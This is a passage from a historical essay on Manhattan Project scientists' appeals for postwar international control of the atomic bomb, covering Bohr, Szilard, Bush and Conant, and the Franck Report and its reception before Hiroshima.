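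Most historians who discuss the question defend him. Badash and colleagues say that the scientists overrated German science and technology but were "fully justified at that time" in fearing Germany. Wellerstein thinks the fears were arguably reasonable until 1942. The letter's modest requests strengthen this defence. Einstein asked the government to stay in touch, look for ore and help speed up some experiments, and a 10 per cent chance of a German bomb would have justified that. The same defence does not automatically cover the crash programme of 1942 to 1945. That programme cost about 300,000 times the $6,000 Szilard had named in 1939, and the people who ran it had intelligence services that Einstein and Szilard never had.

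## Private appeals about postwar control, 1942 to May 1945

Before Hiroshima, several scientists who worried about how the bomb would affect world politics raised their concerns with senior leaders, despite the secrecy rules. Niels Bohr spoke to Churchill and Roosevelt, Bush and Conant wrote to the Secretary of War, and Szilard met the future Secretary of State. None of them changed American policy at the time.

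Officials had noticed the problem before any of these appeals. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Bush and Roosevelt discussed postwar control at some length in October 1941, but the discussion led to nothing. In December 1942 Bush's Military Policy Committee told Wallace, Stimson and Marshall, in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, that atomic energy raised postwar questions "of the greatest gravity". The committee recommended that the President give instructions on them "at the appropriate time" but suggested no date.

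### Szilard and Groves at Chicago

In September 1942 Szilard urged the Met Lab to pay more attention to the politics of the bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. But most of his complaints that autumn were about who ran the project. On 3 September Szilard (1942) asked Compton to put somebody clearly in charge of making uranium metal, and admitted that he had overstepped his authority by getting a company to try a new process on "a mere hunch". On 22 October Compton told him that engineers would be responsible for designing the production reactors. Compton also hoped to relieve Szilard of his division soon so that Szilard could concentrate on one of the designs.

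Compton then worried that Szilard might quit. On 28 October Groves drafted a letter for Stimson to sign, asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war. Groves never sent it, because Compton and Szilard came to an agreement and Compton hastily telegraphed the news. Wellerstein (2015) prints the draft in *The plot against Leo Szilard* and knows of nobody Groves interned in this way. But Szilard's biographer William Lanouette, commenting on the article, notes that Groves recalled taking the idea to the Secretary of War's office, so it was probably more than a fit of temper.

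Groves settled for surveillance. His agents followed Szilard and found nothing, and in June 1943 security officials recommended ending the surveillance. Groves told them to continue despite "the barrenness of the results", arguing that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. He applied much the same standard to the German bomb in January 1944.

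In 1942 Szilard told Compton that he had mixed feelings about creating a weapon when nobody could know who would use it or against whom. But he was not yet arguing against its use, and in January 1944 he wrote to Bush to urge him to hurry. He argued that unless somebody used atomic weapons in the war, the public would not understand how destructive they were and would not make the sacrifices needed for peace. Szilard had wanted the bomb as a deterrent against Hitler, but for a time he also had a postwar reason for wanting it used.

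The following month he wrote *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), notes for a meeting. He complained of an "exclusion principle", by which the government gave authority to people who knew only what others told them about the work. Compartmentalisation also stopped the scientists from forming a collective opinion and putting it on record. When Bush set up the Chicago project, for example, the scientists all thought it was a mistake to give someone other than Compton authority over its materials. Nobody recorded this, and Bush found out only gradually, through private conversations with three of them.

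Nearly all of these complaints were technical, and some of Szilard's forecasts were too pessimistic. He gave the Hanford reactors and one of the Oak Ridge separation plants about an even chance of working, and both worked. Still, his point about how decisions were made applied at least as much to policy, which even fewer people could discuss.

### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union

Bohr was much harder to dismiss than Szilard. He was among the most admired physicists alive, and after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943 he joined the British team working on the bomb. In a statement reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he said he was able to put his views to the British and American governments from the beginning of 1944.

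Niels Bohr set out his views on postwar control in a memorandum of 3 July 1944, parts of which he later published in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*. He expected the bomb to change all future warfare and the American and British lead to be temporary. Unless governments agreed in time on how to control the new materials, he argued, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any advantage from that lead. He therefore wanted Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project, without handing over designs, before they used the bomb and while the three countries were still allies. He thought Stalin would be more likely to accept controls if he first learned of the bomb from his allies rather than from its use.

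Bohr also thought control might work through openness. If scientists everywhere could exchange results and visit one another, a secret programme would be hard to hide, because other physicists would notice when their colleagues dropped out of sight. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, thinks this put too much faith in scientists. A government could run a hidden programme and find people willing to lie about it, and "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism". This is a serious objection to relying on openness alone for control, but a weaker objection to telling Stalin that the project existed. Soviet spies were already reporting on it, so an official announcement would have given away little.

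Churchill saw Bohr in May 1944 and was not persuaded. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), dated 22 May, Bohr reported on the scientific side of the American work and again warned about future competition between countries. Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to keep the bomb to themselves and use their monopoly to secure the peace. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, neither government could give a third country information about the bomb without the other's consent. Even if Bohr had won Roosevelt over, Roosevelt would have needed Churchill's consent to tell Stalin.

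Bohr reached Roosevelt that summer through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of the President. Roosevelt listened to him briefly. Bohr was hard to follow, and an essay on him in The New York Review of Books remarks that even wise men have found it easy to miss his point.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

On 18 September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and agreed on a short memorandum about "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. The text in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* has three points:

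- They rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. The project would stay secret, and when a bomb was ready they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against Japan, with a warning that the bombardment would continue until Japan surrendered.
- Britain and the United States would go on working together on military and commercial uses after the war, unless both agreed to stop.
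- Officials should look into Bohr's activities and make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers. On 22 September he called in Bush, who recorded the conversation in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944). Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, was also there. Roosevelt was worried about security and wanted to know whether the project trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had learned of it. Bush and Cherwell vouched for Bohr. Bush suspected that Frankfurter had heard about the bomb from someone connected with a group of disgruntled physicists, who had also got to see Eleanor Roosevelt. The next day even Groves agreed with Bush that Bohr was unlikely to give away the project's more important secrets.

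Bush knew Bohr's ideas only at second hand and misunderstood them. He thought Bohr wanted the bomb used as a threat against Germany and the peace kept afterwards by Britain and the United States, which was close to Churchill's position and nearly the opposite of Bohr's. Bush had independently come to believe in openness, so he ought to have been Bohr's best ally in Washington.

Roosevelt also asked Bush whether they should drop the bomb on the Japanese, or test it in the United States and use it only as a threat. Bush replied that the question had many sides and that they could postpone it for quite a time, and Roosevelt agreed, according to Bush's account the next day in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (23 September 1944). Nine months later, the Met Lab scientists pressed almost the same question on the government, without knowing that Roosevelt had raised it.

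The agreement remained secret after Roosevelt died. Truman knew nothing of it when he took office, and American officials had no authenticated copy. Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it, according to an editors' note on *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### Bush and Conant write to Stimson

On 19 September, the day after the Hyde Park agreement, Bush and Conant approached Stimson about releasing some information on the project. Gosling writes that they thought a free country could not keep the secret for long. They did not know what Roosevelt had signed, and Bush was appalled when he began to suspect it. He wrote to Conant that they were "not the normal advisers of the President" on international relations, but should now tell those who normally advised him to insist on giving their advice.

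Bush saw Stimson on 25 September and recorded the meeting in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (25 September 1944). He told Stimson that if Britain and the United States tried to control the peace of the world with the bomb, the Soviet Union might make extraordinary efforts to build its own in secret, and the two sides might clash in perhaps twenty years. He argued that full scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely. Stimson seemed to agree with much of this but doubted he could get Roosevelt's attention long enough to discuss it properly. He thought they should try anyway, if only "to make the record complete". Stimson was tired and overworked, so Bush offered to draft something.

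Bush and Conant gave Stimson their analysis at the end of the month. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they proposed that all countries share their scientific information through an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter laboratories, factories and military sites anywhere in the world. Such inspections went further than relying on scientists to notice when their colleagues disappeared, and they answer part of Wellerstein's objection. Bush and Conant's forecast was fairly accurate. The first Soviet test came five years later, in August 1949, whereas Groves was saying in 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty years.

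Neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

In October Bush tried to get round the secrecy by suggesting to Conant that they draw up a plan for the international control of biological weapons, with open exchange among biologists and regular conferences on epidemics. Officials thought biological warfare was unlikely in the current war, so people could discuss it fairly freely, and the answers might later apply to the bomb. Bush called the idea "an entering wedge". It was ingenious, but it also shows how constrained he was, since even the government's chief scientific administrator could get a proper discussion of atomic policy only by using another subject as cover.

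### The Jeffries report and Rotblat's departure

At Chicago, Compton appointed a committee to consider the future of atomic research. Its chairman was Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, and its members included Fermi and Franck. They gave Compton their report, *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, in November 1944. Much of it concerned the uses of atomic energy in science and industry, and how the country should organise and pay for research after the war. The committee also warned that no nation could keep a lasting monopoly on atomic weapons, and called for an international authority with police powers to control them.

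The Jeffries report had no visible effect on government policy. It mattered mostly in Chicago, where it gave the scientists an officially approved reason to discuss politics. Franck led a much more pointed effort the following June.

Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, is the one well-known case of a scientist quitting the project for reasons of conscience. He had come with the British team because he feared a German bomb. By his own account, published about forty years later, he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its effort, he asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

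Rotblat's departure made no difference to the bomb, because Los Alamos had plenty of other physicists. The project's rules barred him from explaining his resignation publicly, and he kept his promise, so it remained a private act that nobody there had a chance to follow or even argue about. His influence came much later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences on arms control with Szilard and others.

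### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

By the spring of 1945 Szilard had changed his mind about using the bomb. Germany was nearly beaten, and he found no sign that senior officials were discussing what the work was now for. In March he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, warning that the United States might set off an arms race with the Soviet Union. He suggested delaying the bomb's use, setting up international controls and creating a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could give their views. Eleanor Roosevelt offered him an appointment for 8 May.

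Szilard recalled showing the memorandum to Compton and expecting a scolding for going outside channels. Instead, Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Szilard went back to his office in high spirits, and within five minutes Compton's assistant came to tell him that Roosevelt had died.

Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that a project this large must employ somebody from Kansas City, where Truman had begun his political career, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, read the memorandum carefully and admitted he had at first been suspicious because the request came through Kansas City. Connelly said Truman wanted Szilard to see James Byrnes, who had held high office during the war and was now a private citizen in Spartanburg, South Carolina.

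Szilard went there on 28 May with Urey and Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director. By his account, he told Byrnes that using the bomb against Japan might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard answered that such a large country almost certainly had low-grade ore, which would be good enough for atomic energy even though nobody had bothered to mine it for radium. He also thought it a mistake to reveal the bomb, even by testing it, before the government had a postwar policy. Byrnes said the project had cost two billion dollars and asked how Congress could be expected to pay for more research if it saw no results.

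Byrnes and Szilard disagreed most deeply about the Soviet Union. Byrnes thought that if American military power impressed the Soviets, they might become more manageable and withdraw from Hungary and Romania. He reminded Szilard that Szilard himself came from Hungary. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that rattling the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and thought that Hungary mattered little compared with an arms race that could destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union.

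Byrnes remembered the meeting differently in his 1958 memoir, *All in One Lifetime*. He wrote that Szilard wanted scientists to discuss policy with the Cabinet, which Byrnes thought undesirable, and that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policy-making made a bad impression. The two accounts are compatible, and each man probably remembered what had annoyed him. If Byrnes's account is even roughly right, Szilard had partly alienated him before getting to the substance. The Nuclear Museum reports that Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum on to Truman.

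Szilard had also misunderstood Byrnes's role. He guessed that Truman might want Byrnes to run the uranium project after the war, and was puzzled when Byrnes showed no interest in its future. Byrnes was about to become Secretary of State and was already Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, which would discuss the use of the bomb three days later.

On the way home Szilard stopped in Washington to see Oppenheimer, who was there for that discussion. Oppenheimer did not share Szilard's objection to bombing Japanese cities, but thought the United States should tell the Soviets beforehand. He asked Szilard whether the Soviets wouldn't understand if they were told. Szilard replied, "They'll understand it only too well."

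The Army was furious about the trip. Groves told Bartky that Szilard had committed a grave security breach by giving Byrnes a secret document. Groves's memorandum of 1 June described Szilard as "untrustworthy and uncooperative" and said that the project had kept him on only for security reasons. Compton tried to calm things down by making the scientists' discussions official, and he appointed the committee that wrote the Franck Report.

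### Why access achieved so little

Secrecy did much to weaken these appeals. It limited the number of listeners and kept people who agreed with one another apart. Bush misreported Bohr's views to Conant, Stimson had no copy of an agreement that committed his own government, and Szilard wrote to Roosevelt about international control six months after Bush and Conant had made a similar case to Stimson. Any two of these appeals might have been harder to put off if made together. Nobody outside the project could back them up, so an official who disliked the message could drop it.

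Timing made this easier, because in September 1944 the bomb was still almost a year away and neither Roosevelt nor Stimson had to decide anything about it that month. Bush himself advised leaving the question of Japan for later. By the time Szilard met Byrnes, a decision was only days away, but the government had already spent two billion dollars and Byrnes was worried about how to justify the expense. Szilard came to think his request for delay had been a mistake because, he said, a government forms a policy only under pressure, and a bomb that stayed secret would have created none.

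But better access would not have solved everything. Churchill and Byrnes both wanted to use the bomb to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, and more time with Bohr or Szilard probably would not have changed their minds. Bush and Conant's case is more frustrating, because Stimson was sympathetic and their paper still got no further than him.

Their proposal eventually resurfaced. Stimson put Bush and Conant on the Interim Committee, and on 6 June 1945 he described to Truman an international control body with full power to inspect. Later that month, at the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, the committee recommended telling the Soviets about the bomb before using it, which was part of what Bohr had wanted. Scientists' advice had more influence once some of them sat on a committee responsible for making recommendations. But Byrnes was also a member, and the committee mostly followed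 him in wanting the United States to stay ahead.

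## The Franck Report of June 1945

The Interim Committee had already recommended a surprise attack on Japan when scientists at the Met Lab wrote down their case against one. Stimson chaired the committee, whose other members were Bush, Conant, Byrnes, Stimson's assistant George Harrison, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton and the physicist Karl Compton, Arthur's brother. On 31 May 1945 they met with General Marshall and the four physicists of the Scientific Panel. According to *The Interim Committee Report*, a chapter of Gosling's history, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might convince the Japanese to surrender. The group discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it. Burr recounts in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) that they wanted the greatest possible psychological effect and agreed that the best target would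 be a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". On 6 June Stimson told Truman that the committee advised bombing Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Arthur Compton wanted his staff to have a say, and he briefed them at Chicago on 2 June. Members of the Scientific Panel were free to tell their people that the Interim Committee existed. By 6 June fifteen project scientists had written a letter, now in Szilard's papers at the UC San Diego Library, suggesting that a chemist, Urey, be added to the Panel. It is less clear how much Compton said about Japan. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the recommendation to bomb without warning, but the scientists who responded mentioned only the committee's creation and wrote as if the use of the bomb were still undecided.

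Franck chaired the group that took up the bomb's political and social problems. Its other members were Szilard, Seaborg, Rabinowitch, the physicists Donald Hughes and Joyce Stearns, and a doctor, James Nickson. Rabinowitch drafted the text in about a week. He later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. The original, dated 11 June, was sixteen pages long. The version that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed in May 1946 differs in places that affect the argument.

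### Why the American lead could not last

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) claimed no authority on international policy and wrote as a small group of citizens who happened to know of a grave danger unknown to the rest of the world. Scientists had often been able to offer some defence against the weapons they invented, but this group could offer none against nuclear bombs. They thought protection could come only from politics, ideally from an international authority strong enough to prevent war, and failing that, from an agreement to avoid a nuclear arms race.

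Some officials hoped to do without an agreement by keeping the bomb secret, controlling the world's uranium or building a larger arsenal than anyone else. The Franck Report argued that none of these would work.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. Scientists everywhere knew the basic facts of fission. The British knew nearly as much as the Americans, the French could catch up fast, and Soviet physicists had understood the implications in 1940. After the war, project scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. Officials already accepted most of this. On 25 April, Stimson had told Truman that the United States almost certainly could not remain the only country able to build the bomb (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*), and on 31 May the Interim Committee conceded that the secrets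 could not be kept for long.

Uranium was more contentious. Franck's group acknowledged that Western powers controlled the largest known deposits. But the old Czechoslovakian mines were outside Western control, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium and covered a fifth of the world's land. The group thought it unlikely that such a country had no large reserves, and argued that American security should not depend on that possibility. According to minutes published by the State Department, however, Groves said there was no evidence of any high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. He relied even more on buying up ore than on secrecy to preserve the American monopoly, according to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012). Franck's group had the better argument, which Szilard had already tried on Byrnes.

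They then considered whether superior industry could keep the United States safe in an arms race. They thought it would give the country more and better bombs, but that these would not prevent a surprise attack. A weaker enemy, afraid of being outgunned, might be more tempted to strike first. It could hide "infernal machines" in every major American city and explode them all at once, while the United States would have to retaliate by air, perhaps against a country whose factories and people were widely scattered. In April, by contrast, Groves (1945) had written in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the United States would be much safer in the future if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

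The underlying disagreement between Franck's group and Groves was about deterrence. No country has yet used nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed country, and fear of retaliation is a large part of the usual explanation. The scientists underrated that fear, perhaps because they imagined smuggled bombs whose source might be unclear. But they were right that a larger arsenal would not stop other countries from building their own.

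### Three square miles per bomb

Franck's group supported their point about surprise attack by estimating the power of future bombs. In ten years, they wrote, a bomb might contain 20 kilograms of active material, of which 6 per cent, or 1.2 kilograms, would undergo fission. Each kilogram that fissions releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, so the explosion would equal roughly 20,000 tons, the figure they gave. It would destroy about three square miles of a city. They also expected bombs weighing less than a ton that could destroy over ten square miles.

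They then supposed that an enemy had ten tons of atomic explosive, and estimated that he could destroy 500 square miles or more. They did not show how they got this figure, but it was cautious. At 20 kilograms each, ten tons would make about 450 bombs, enough for some 1,350 square miles if every bomb worked and no two hit the same place. Their description of possible targets gives the same total of 500, since they thought anyone could pick out a hundred American districts of five square miles each whose destruction would be "a staggering blow to the nation".

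They concluded from this that an attack would not be worth making if no 500 square miles of the country contained enough people and industry for their loss to be crippling. Without an agreement, the only protection they could see was to break up the big cities and scatter their inhabitants and factories. They admitted that this would be enormously difficult, but wanted the government to see what it would have to consider if diplomacy failed. They put the area of the United States at about six million square miles, roughly double the true figure. The mistake hardly matters, because 500 square miles is still only about one part in 6,000 of the true area.

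The Franck Report made a more serious mistake in placing the 20,000-ton bomb "ten years hence". The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT and the Nagasaki bomb with about 21,000, by Burr's figures, and both fell within two months of the report. Groves had told Stimson in April to expect 5,000 to 20,000 tons from each bomb "now". The Chicago scientists evidently did not know what Los Alamos expected, as a direct result of compartmentalisation. This weakened their case, because they argued that the first bombs would be too small and inefficient to break Japan's will to fight. The error was not visible in the edited text published in 1946, because someone had changed "ten years hence" to "at present".

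The two estimates were closer for later bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so destroying ten square miles instead of three takes about six times the energy, or 120,000 tons of TNT. Groves thought bombs might ultimately reach 100,000 tons. Both estimates soon looked small because by 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union were adding hydrogen weapons to their arsenals, according to New Politics' *The Obliteration of Hiroshima* (1996).

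### If an agreement was possible, and if it was not

Franck's group thought every country, including the Soviet Union, would dread nuclear war, so only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. They therefore thought it mattered how the bomb was first revealed. If the United States secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly used it, other countries would struggle to believe that it wanted such weapons abolished. The loss of trust might outweigh the military benefit and the American lives saved. The group compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using gas even to shorten the war with Japan.

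Bohr had also argued that trust depended on how the Soviet Union learned of the bomb, but he wanted a private approach to Stalin before anyone used it. Franck's group proposed a public demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, watched by representatives of all the United Nations, then the wartime alliance against Germany and Japan. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

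They thought the United States might still bomb Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum telling Japan to surrender or at least to evacuate the target. *False Dissenters* (2001) points out that commentators have often mistaken this position for unconditional opposition to using the bomb. The conditional proposal required much less of the government, though winning the approval of the whole alliance would have taken time.

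Franck's group also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, they argued, the United States had every reason to delay its start. American scientists had needed about three years to produce the first bomb material. They were about to learn to make more of it from common uranium and thorium, and could have a substantial stockpile in another five or six years. Until then, the group wanted other countries to remain unsure whether a bomb worked at all.

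A surprise attack therefore looked like a mistake whether or not an agreement was possible, so readers could accept the scientists' conclusion without sharing their hopes. But the same reasoning supported an early demonstration if an agreement was likely, and keeping the bomb hidden if it was not. The scientists said so in their summary, and added that even a pessimist might want an early demonstration if the public would not otherwise pay for more research, or if leaks would make other countries suspicious. Szilard was still weighing both possibilities that summer, when he drafted a letter calling the timing of a demonstration "a question of expediency".

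The Franck Report's advice to those who doubted that international control was possible was weak because it depended on the Soviets not knowing about the bomb project. Soviet spies were already inside the project, so keeping the bomb out of the war would probably have delayed the arms race by less than Franck's group hoped.

Franck's committee closed the report with suggestions for international control. An international board could station agents at uranium mines and ration the ore, which would also prevent countries from generating nuclear power. Alternatively, it could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium. They suggested diluting the purified material so that a country would need two or three years to make it usable in bombs. *Nuclear Time Capsule* (Vaynman, 2005) credits them with recognising early that nuclear materials were the best point at which to stop the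 spread of weapons. They also insisted that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" without real inspection, so they were less trusting than Bohr.

### The Soviet test and the forecasts

Franck's group predicted that without an agreement, the arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the bomb's first demonstration. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

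The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. This was very close to the forecast, which matched the one Bush and Conant had given Stimson in 1944. The industrialists who met the Interim Committee on 1 June 1945 had convinced its members that the United States was three to ten years ahead in building the necessary plants. *To the Grave*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that after the test members of Congress debated in a secret meeting whether they could ever trust experts, especially the leading physicists, who agreed that the Soviet bomb was real.

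The forecast about drawing even in eight to ten years, which meant 1953 to 1955, is harder to score. The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen weapons by then, so the prediction was roughly right about technology, but it was far off about numbers. By most estimates the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1955, and the Soviet stockpile did not become larger until the late 1970s. Franck's group did say that the United States would need to keep working intensively, but they did not define "even". Their argument depended less on the number of warheads than on whether the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, which it could do long before it had as many bombs.

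The Soviet test in 1949 confirms the Franck Report's forecast about how fast other countries could build a bomb, but not its claim that a surprise attack would cause an arms race. The Soviet project had begun during the war, and Stalin might have built a bomb however he learned of the American one. The test therefore cannot show that a demonstration would have slowed other countries down.

### From Chicago to the Interim Committee

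Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the report with one of Stimson's assistants. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it.

In a covering note, Compton urged Stimson to study the report but complained that it did not mention "the probable net saving of many lives" from using the bomb. He also objected that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

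Compton's complaint about lives was not quite fair, because Franck's group did weigh the American lives that the bomb might save, whether or not they assumed an international agreement was possible. But they didn't estimate how many people would die if the war went on, an omission that an official planning an invasion would have noticed. Compton's other objection, that the world would not be adequately warned unless the bomb was used in the war, was stronger. Szilard had made much the same argument to Bush in January 1944. A demonstration would have given some warning, but a crater on an empty island would probably have frightened people less than a destroyed city.

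The Scientific Panel replied on 16 June, in two pages that Oppenheimer signed for all four members. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. They reported that their fellow scientists disagreed about its first use. They themselves concluded that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and therefore saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Although the bomb's use was a political and military problem, they disclaimed any special competence in such problems in their last paragraph.

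The Panel had answered a somewhat different question from the one Franck's group asked. As von Hippel and Yoshida point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016), Franck wanted a demonstration for the allies, to prepare for arms control, whereas the Panel considered one for Japan, to end the war. Franck's group had never promised that a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The Panel did consider the longer term, and leaned towards colleagues who believed that military use would improve international prospects, because those colleagues cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. It gave no reasons for this in its two pages, though that was the point it most needed to argue with Franck.

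Compton's position did not help the dissenters. He had encouraged their discussions and passed on their report, but he criticised it in the covering note and then helped write the Panel's answer. Franck's group had no representative on the Panel and no chance to reply.

On 21 June the Interim Committee again recommended using the bomb at the earliest opportunity and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, another chapter of Gosling's history, says the Committee sided with the Panel. The Committee also advised Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb at their upcoming conference, which some scientists on both sides of the argument supported. Harrison summarised the Franck Report's main points in a memorandum to Stimson on 26 June, so Stimson probably knew the gist of the report by then, even if he had not seen the document itself.

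Bard, a member of the Interim Committee, had second thoughts. On 27 June he wrote that Japan should get some preliminary warning, so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". His memorandum had no effect. On 4 July the British government formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, according to minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), an Allied body that Stimson chaired.

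### Would a demonstration have worked?

The people at the lunch on 31 May had several objections to a demonstration. The bomb might be a dud. The Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and a later attack would lose its shock value. The United States would also have very few bombs to spare. In April Groves had expected one uranium bomb around 1 August and a plutonium bomb later that month.

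The worries about prisoners and the plane applied only if the United States told Japan in advance and exploded the bomb over Japanese territory. They did not apply to Franck's proposal for a desert or an island under American control. A dud in front of allied observers would have been embarrassing, but the risk fell sharply after 16 July, when the plutonium bomb worked in New Mexico. That test also suggests an answer to the shortage of bombs. The Army was going to explode one in a desert anyway, so inviting foreign observers would not have used up another. But they would have been watching an untested design, and there were only five weeks between the report and the test to get the alliance to agree.

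The loss of surprise was a drawback for anyone whose main aim was to shock Japan into surrender. Franck's group accepted it because they gave more weight to the future agreement.

It is much harder to judge whether a demonstration would have moved the government in Tokyo. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across and so wide enough to avoid damage on land. The light would have peaked about a second and a half after detonation and faded to a tenth of its peak by about eight seconds. Few officials would have been watching, and nothing would have remained to show the others. A forest within 50 kilometres of the city would have been better, because people in Tokyo would have seen the flash and officials could then have inspected about three kilometres of burned and flattened trees.

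They think this might "possibly" have affected Japan's leaders as much as the real bombings did. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were 700 and 950 kilometres from Tokyo. The army received accurate reports of the damage, but its leaders played down the danger and reportedly told the cabinet that an ordinary bomb might have caused the explosion at Hiroshima.

Wellerstein is more doubtful. As the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?* summarises his view, Japan's Supreme Council met to discuss surrender within six hours of the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August, but the bombing of Hiroshima two days earlier had prompted a much less decisive response. He suspects that if destroying a city was not entirely enough, a harmless explosion would not have been either.

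This is a good argument against expecting a demonstration to end the war, but it also weakens the case for bombing cities. If Soviet entry mattered most, the bombs may have saved fewer lives than their defenders believed, and the United States had less to lose by trying something else. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet attack each contributed to Japan's surrender.

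The prospects for Franck's own purpose were also poor. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a demonstration and an offer of international control would have stopped the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia. They also doubt that restraint in 1945 would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of the two bombings did. Compton had made a version of that argument in his covering note. The argument may well be correct, but nobody could have known that in June 1945, and it is an uncomfortable justification for killing people in two cities.

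### Could the report still have changed the decision?

Franck reached Washington more than a month before the first test and almost two months before the attack on Hiroshima. But the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation on 1 June, and Truman had heard it on 6 June, so the scientists were asking officials to reverse a policy, though they seem to have thought they were helping to form one.

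That policy was also older than the committee. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) wrote that Roosevelt and his advisers had steadily pursued the bomb since 1941, partly as a "great new instrument" for shortening the war. Stimson added that he never heard any responsible member of the government suggest that it should not be used. He apparently did not know that Roosevelt had once asked Bush about using it only as a threat. The historian Robert Norris, whom Burr quotes, describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans". Other historians, including Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, think Truman made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Either way, Truman did not choose between an attack and a demonstration, because nobody told him a demonstration was an option.

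Better access would have been of limited help. Sherwin observes that Franck's group and Truman's advisers both assumed an atomic attack on Japan would shock the Soviet Union. The scientists thought the shock would ruin the chance of an agreement, while several officials thought it would be useful. In mid-May Stimson had said the United States held a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow, and Byrnes had made much the same point to Szilard. More evidence about how soon the Soviets would have a bomb could not have settled that disagreement.

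The report almost certainly came too late to win a demonstration. A warning to Japan was a more realistic aim. Bard wanted one, and on 6 June Stimson had told Truman that he worried about what bombing civilians would do to the country's reputation. If a committee member had received a short memorandum before 31 May asking only for a warning, it would have had a better chance, though probably still not a good one. Rabinowitch remembered living behind "a kind of soundproof wall" in the summer of 1945, when people could write to Washington or go there and never get any reaction. In July, Szilard tried again with a petition addressed to the President.

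### What the censor removed

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. The scientists were then campaigning for the McMahon bill, and publication would show that they had seen the political problems before Hiroshima. In February the Army sent him eight changes to make.

Some of the censor's changes had a plausible connection with security. The censor cut references to thorium, which Groves had been secretly trying to buy up. Franck's group had also called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket, and the censor changed "million" to "thousand". Wellerstein suspects that the larger number hinted too strongly at the hydrogen bomb.

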